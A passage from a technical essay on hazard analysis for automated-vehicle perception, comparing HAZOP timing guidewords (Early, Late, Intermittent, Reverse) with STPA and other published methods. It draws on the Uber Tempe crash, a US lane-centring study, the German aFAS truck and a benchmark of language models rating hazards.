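A more stable class would not have been enough. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system in which an object's class changes while the estimate of its size grows. It suggests favouring the class that is most probable across the object's whole history. This should work well for that system, because the class it assigned most often was correct for 47 of 48 objects. In Tempe, however, the most common class could only have been vehicle, other or bicycle. A steady classification of "vehicle" would have met a requirement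 for a stable class, but the software would still have predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane.

Designers can also choose a more cautious rule for objects that the software cannot classify. Uber's software treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes a Cruise car with a different rule. The car lost track of a pedestrian when another car hit them and knocked them into its path. It then detected unclassified "occupied space", which its software treated as a pedestrian, but this was 0.41 seconds before impact, too late for the rule to prevent a collision. In Tempe, the software had detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, but treating it as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software also predicted that pedestrians might cross away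 from a crosswalk.

Models based on missed frames would not have identified the danger in Tempe. *The missing link* and the later Waterloo and Denso model assume that a track survives short gaps in detection, but Uber's software discarded Herzberg's history while still detecting her. A team that relies on such a tracker therefore needs another derived safety requirement, such as "a change of class shall not delete an object's earlier positions".

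*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) offers a more suitable test. In one of its simulations, the car detects every obstacle in every frame but has a set probability of losing the track of an obstacle it has already detected. A team could adapt this test by making the car lose an object's history whenever the object's classification changes.

### What Uber changed

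Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.
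- It allowed braking to build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on during automated driving.
- Each car had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted her path correctly and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

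The simulation does not show how much the retained history contributed, because the new software also classified her correctly. To find out, Uber would have had to give the new path predictor the original sequence of classes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but its cars were then driving at up to 25 mph, not the 45 mph at which it had tested in Tempe.

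In 2020, Uber promised to publish more information about the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

### Would a guideword session have found the fault?

A HAZOP team could easily have found the deviation before the crash by applying Intermittent to "class of an object ahead", which gives "the class keeps changing". To find the fault in the design, the team would also have had to ask what the path predictor did with a newly classified object. That question should come up in the next step of a HAZOP study, when the team looks for consequences, rather than directly from the guideword. A designer who knew that the software discarded the object's history could have answered it.

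The published York worksheets would probably not have led a team that far. None of their 20 parameters is an object's class or its earlier positions. The input rows list the causes of Intermittent as faults in sensors or data, misinterpretation of the data, and environmental factors, none of which points to a track losing its history.

A more direct approach is to make "tracking history" a parameter and apply the guideword No to it. The team would find the cause, which is that a change of class deletes the history, and the consequence, which is that the software then treats a moving person as static. But the team would need a diagram detailed enough to show where the software stores earlier positions and when it deletes them.

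The crash is also weak evidence that Intermittent helps teams find such faults in advance, because Molloy and McDermid already knew the cause when they chose the crash to illustrate the guideword. A fairer test would be to give the guidewords and a description of Uber's original software to engineers who did not know about the crash.

Uber knew about some of the weaknesses before the crash. It had deliberately chosen the braking delay and had trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. According to the NTSB's supporting document, Uber had also already planned some technical and operational changes.

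If a team had applied Late to emergency braking, it would probably have recorded the one-second delay as a cause and the operator as the safeguard. The team would then have had to ask whether one person could stay attentive enough for that role. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety department, and its head of operations was also acting as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

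## Other hazard analyses of automated vehicles and what they do with timing

A team with no guideword for lateness could have found Uber's one-second braking delay only if someone had thought of it unprompted. Several other groups have published hazard analyses of automated vehicles, most with fewer words for timing than the York list. The most detailed is a US government study that applied three methods, including HAZOP, to the same automated lane centring system and published the worksheets.

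### Seven guidewords for lane centring

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, carried out for NHTSA between July 2015 and October 2016. It covers a generic system in which sensors find the lane markings and a control module calculates how far the car is from its intended path and sends a steering request. The researchers listed 24 functions, from detecting the left lane markings to storing data, and applied seven guidewords to each. More, Less and Intermittent are also on the York list, while "loss of function" corresponds to No and "incorrect direction" to Reverse. The other two are "not requested", for a function that acts when it shouldn't, and "locked function", for an output that stays the same when it should change.

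Seven guidewords and 24 functions give 168 combinations. Some produced no malfunction and others produced two, for a total of 153 malfunctions. The analysts judged that 113 of these could lead to at least one of five hazards for the whole car: steering too little, steering too much, disengaging unexpectedly, handing over control badly, or interfering with other vehicle systems.

The list does not include Early or Late, but the full worksheets in NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) contain some deviations that a York team would record under those guidewords.

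| York guideword | Closest rows in the US worksheets | Judged hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Left and right lane markings swapped; another vehicle's movement detected in the wrong direction | All 10 rows |
| Intermittent | Lane markings or other vehicles detected intermittently | 20 of 24 rows |
| Early | The driver gets an alert with more lead time than needed | No |
| Late | The driver gets an alert with too little lead time or urgency | Yes |

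The analysts produced the alert rows by applying More and Less to lead time. They also applied these guidewords to the frequency of four functions, such as detecting the road with sensors. In all four, they judged a higher frequency harmless and a lower one hazardous.

A team can therefore find timing errors without timing guidewords if it treats time as a quantity. The US analysts did this for alerts but not for detection. Their seven rows for lane markings on the left include missing markings, phantom markings and markings that never update, but not correct markings that are reported late. Never updating is an extreme case of lateness, and a team that considers only that case won't find out how much delay the car can tolerate.

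The earlier lane-keeping figures give an idea of that limit. A car travelling at 31 metres a second enters a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres and goes straight on until it receives the new curvature. It drifts about 4 centimetres if the curvature arrives 0.3 seconds late, and reaches the edge of its lane if the delay is 1.4 seconds.

The worksheets also assign hazards to malfunctions without specifying a driving situation. This keeps them short, but it can't distinguish a harmless gap in the lane markings on a straight road from a dangerous one in a curve. Becker and colleagues considered the situation only later, when they rated the five hazards in 48 combinations of speed, road type, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. ISO 26262 rates hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid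 the harm. All five hazards received a D for cars whose drivers need not watch the road.

Some of the judgements are also hard to reconcile. For the function that switches the system off at the driver's request, the analysts rated "does not deactivate" as hazardous and "stuck in activated mode" as not hazardous, although the system stays on either way. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and depends on the analysts' judgement, so 113 is not a precise measure of how many things can go wrong.

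The study covered only malfunctions in the electronics. It excluded perception failures with other causes, such as poor lighting, and therefore most of the ways a learned detector goes wrong. A later report from the same centre, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), covered hazards that can arise without a malfunction.

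### Timing in STPA

The US study also used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the control-based method that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed. Analysts proceed as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a crash, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, including controllers, sensors, actuators and the driver.
3. List the commands that each controller can give, and work out when each command would be unsafe. Analysts call these cases unsafe control actions.
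4. Search the loops for causes of each unsafe control action.

The US analysts considered timing in step 3, when they examined six ways a command could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give the command, or give it when it shouldn't. The command's duration, strength or starting time could be wrong, or the car might carry it out incorrectly. They judged that starting a steering correction towards the intended path too soon could make the car steer too much, and starting it too late could make the car steer too little.

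Every STPA team using this list has to consider Early and Late for every command. The list has no separate word for Intermittent, although a command that keeps dropping out could come up under "duration too short". It has no word for Reverse either, but the analysts covered it by considering whether a command would move the car towards its intended path or away from it.

Analysts can also apply STPA to a sensor's output. Hawkins describes an analysis of adaptive cruise control that treats the supply of radar data as a control action. One of its unsafe cases is radar data that arrives too late when the vehicle ahead is already too close. This is much like a York deviation, which also includes the context that makes it dangerous.

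### Why 113 and 1,005 measure different things

STPA produced 1,005 causal factors in the US study, almost nine times the number of hazardous malfunctions from HAZOP. Causal factors and malfunctions are different things, so the ratio doesn't compare how many dangers each method found. The table also includes the study's third method, failure mode effects analysis, which works upwards from the ways each part could fail.

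| Method | What one item is | Number |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | One way in which a function can deviate | 153, of which 113 hazardous |
| STPA, step 3 | One command that is unsafe in certain circumstances | 48 |
| Failure mode effects analysis | One possible fault in a part | 211 |
| STPA, step 4 | One way in which a part or connection could cause an unsafe command | 1,005 |

A single HAZOP malfunction can have dozens of causes. For example, a loose connector, a damp connector and a vibrating connector would be three causal factors for the one malfunction "Intermittently detects lane markings". The analysts checked each part and connection against a list of 26 types of cause, which is why 601 of the 1,005 factors are outside disturbances or interference from neighbouring parts, such as vibration, moisture, heat and electromagnetic noise.

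The 48 unsafe control actions are more similar to the HAZOP malfunctions, but they cover only six commands, and the analysts used an algorithm to merge overlapping cases. Without merging, there would have been many more.

Only five of the causal factors are specifically about delay, two in sensor measurements and three in actuation. Another 196 fall into categories that mix delayed signals with missing or inadequate ones. STPA led the analysts to consider late commands thoroughly, but its list of causes dealt mainly with hardware. A team using this list could easily overlook the delay from a tracker that waits for three detections before it confirms an object, because the tracker is working as designed.

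Hawkins calls the search for causes the most challenging part of STPA, because it relies heavily on engineers' knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. A HAZOP team faces the same difficulty when it fills in the "Causes" column.

### Perception or the point of control?

Molloy and McDermid accept that STPA has merit for analysing a whole vehicle. They chose a flow-based method for perception because a perception system processes information and gives no commands. They wanted to find errors in the world model, and a diagram of data moving from camera to detector to tracker shows where those errors can enter.

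A supporter of STPA could reply that timing matters only at the point of control. The premise for this reply appears in Becker and colleagues' account of STPA, published four years before the York method. In STPA, a system becomes hazardous only if a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. On this view, the detector's delay does not affect safety if the brakes come on in time.

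The reply is right about how to judge a delay. Molloy and McDermid themselves define Late by what safe behaviour requires, and their worksheets apply Early and Late only to the brake command and the collision warning. Judging each stage separately can also miss a delay that builds up across several stages. In the earlier street example, the car must start braking within 0.8 seconds of the pedestrian becoming visible. If the detector, tracker and decision software each take 0.3 seconds, none seems slow, but the car starts braking after 0.9 seconds and hits her at about 15 km/h.

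The reply is weaker as advice on where to look. The detector's developers can't work out from "the brake command comes too late" how fast the detector has to be. Somebody still has to divide the 0.8 seconds between the stages, which requires knowing how each stage uses its time. It makes sense to set the deadline at the brakes and then apply Late to every stage before them.

*The missing link* also works backwards, but without timing guidewords. In one example, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle that is too close. The analysis traces this to a sequence of frames in which the system misses the oncoming vehicle or misjudges its position or speed. A late detection is then a run of misses at the start of the sequence, and an intermittent one is a run of misses later on. The approach suits a team that already knows which manoeuvre it is worried about, while guidewords can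 help a team that has not yet identified one.

### A German protective vehicle

A German project called aFAS developed a driverless truck that follows a works vehicle along the motorway hard shoulder, so that a driver who strays onto the shoulder hits the truck instead of the people working there. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016) divided the truck's abilities into perception, planning and action, and gave each group its own guidewords.

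The words for perception are "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". The team combines them with parameters such as an object's position, size and speed. A speed with the wrong sign would be "erroneous", but no word prompts the team to consider a detection that comes late or keeps disappearing. None of the words for planning and action refers to time either.

The method's descriptions of driving situations make timing even harder to notice. The method combines each malfunction with a scene, which Bagschik and colleagues define as a snapshot of the surroundings. A database generates every combination of road layout, traffic, weather, objects on the hard shoulder and the truck's speed, then removes the irrelevant ones. This covers context thoroughly, but a snapshot, like the photographs in the York paper, can't show how long an object has been missing.

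Delay matters for this truck because it follows at two very different distances. It normally stays about 100 metres behind the works vehicle but closes to a very small gap to pass slip roads. When both vehicles are travelling at 10 km/h and the works vehicle brakes to a stop, the gap shrinks by 2.8 metres if the truck brakes just as hard but one second later. That is trivial at 100 metres but could cause a collision when the truck is close behind.

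Bagschik and colleagues also identify a drawback of adding context. A very specific scene is less likely to occur than a general one, so a team may give it a lower exposure rating and therefore a weaker safety requirement. They therefore kept most scene features almost binary, with weather and curvature, for example, either within the system's limits or outside them. A York team that split "late detection of a pedestrian" into wet roads, dark roads and wet dark roads could make each case look rare unless it rated the cases together.

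### Guidewords inside the learned component

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, took guidewords further into the software. They call their method HILLS and tested it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector, to find its dock. HILLS has three levels:

- The system level covers hardware, data transmission and the user.
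- The lifecycle level covers how people collect and label the data and train the network.
- The inner level covers steps inside the network, such as extracting features from an image.

At the lifecycle level, Qi and colleagues redefined three guidewords. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting, while "Less" and "More" refer to the amount of data. None of the three concerns time, although Qi and colleagues mention Early and Late among the guidewords HAZOP teams commonly use.

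Time does appear in the "Cause" column at the system level. A temporary loss of camera data can make the robot's path erratic, and a permanent loss can leave it short of power. The analysts put both under the guideword No, so they distinguished temporary from permanent loss without using Intermittent. They also list "information conflict/lag" as a cause of a wrong value.

HILLS is more useful for explaining why a detector makes mistakes. The York worksheets give little more than "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, whereas HILLS can trace low accuracy to labelling errors or missing data and suggest a remedy for each. Timing guidewords fit its inner level less well, because a standard YOLO network processes each image separately and keeps no record of its earlier outputs. Apart from the network's own processing time, late and intermittent detections can only be seen in a series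 of its outputs.

### Two analyses from 2026

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, combined a safety analysis with a security analysis, which considers deliberate attacks. They started with five known weaknesses of neural networks (poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness) rather than with guidewords.

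Of the four York deviations, Pavlitska and colleagues explicitly include only Late, under inefficiency. The hazard is that a slow network makes the car brake or steer too late, and the safety goal is to deliver perception results within "safety-critical deadlines", which they do not specify. In their security analysis, they rate the risk of an attacker using flickering lights to slow the network down as medium. They rate the risk from delayed outputs as low and accept it with monitoring, because an attacker would find it hard to exploit. A team that read only the security table might therefore accept a delay that violates the safety goal.

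Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the risk levels using their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Their approach also makes it easy to miss deviations that don't belong to a single weakness. Intermittent detection, for example, could result from poor generalisation or lack of robustness, and neither heading prompts a team to consider gaps in detection.

The other analysis, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether language models can help with this work. It collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses and gave 1,000 of them to nine models, which had to describe the hazard in each case and then rate it on the ISO 26262 scale.

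The models usually identified the people at risk but were poor at rating the hazard. The best score was 0.261, on a measure that weights each rating equally and has a perfect score of 1. A few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly gave the lowest rating, which calls for no special safety measures, to 41% of the cases rated A, B or C, compared with 15% without written reasoning. The models included GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the strongest, so current models may do better.

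One of the mistakes shows how context can change a rating. A car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the situation B, easy to control, but the model rated it D, almost uncontrollable. At 40 km/h, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop, which supports the experts' rating, provided the brakes can overcome the fault.

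All 3,000 cases in SAFARI involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. None involves late, early, intermittent or reversed perception, so SAFARI can't show whether a language model would propose them. Its rating task does include the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. This was the only part of the task where written reasoning consistently helped. A team needs the same kind of figure to decide whether a detection is Late.

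### Do the extra guidewords find more hazards?

None of these studies includes a controlled comparison showing whether adding Reverse, Early, Late or Intermittent helps a team find more hazards. Qi and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of HAZOP with other conventional methods, but comparing whole methods would not isolate the effect of adding a few guidewords.

The US study comes closest, since it applied both HAZOP and STPA to the same system, using Early and Late only in STPA. HAZOP identified five hazards for the whole car and STPA six. The extra one was a car that neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the analysts decided belonged under badly handled changes of control. This was not a controlled test, because the two analyses were part of one project and the STPA work began with a list of hazards drawn from the literature and the analysts' experience.

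Counting hazards at this level would also be a poor measure of the value of Late. A late steering command makes the car steer too little, and the HAZOP analysts had already found that hazard by considering a missing command. Late would instead add a new cause and a new requirement, such as a limit on how old the lane position may be when the controller uses it.

Using more guidewords also makes the analysis take longer. Applying Early and Late to all 24 functions would add as many as 48 combinations to the 153 malfunctions, an increase of almost a third. Guiochet warns that HAZOP results can be questionable when a team has too many guidewords or too few.

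Researchers could test this by planting timing faults in a design and giving several teams the same number of hours to analyse it. Half the teams would use the seven US guidewords, and the other half would use those seven plus Early and Late. The researchers would count the planted faults that each team found, along with any other faults that the teams with the longer list missed because they ran out of time.
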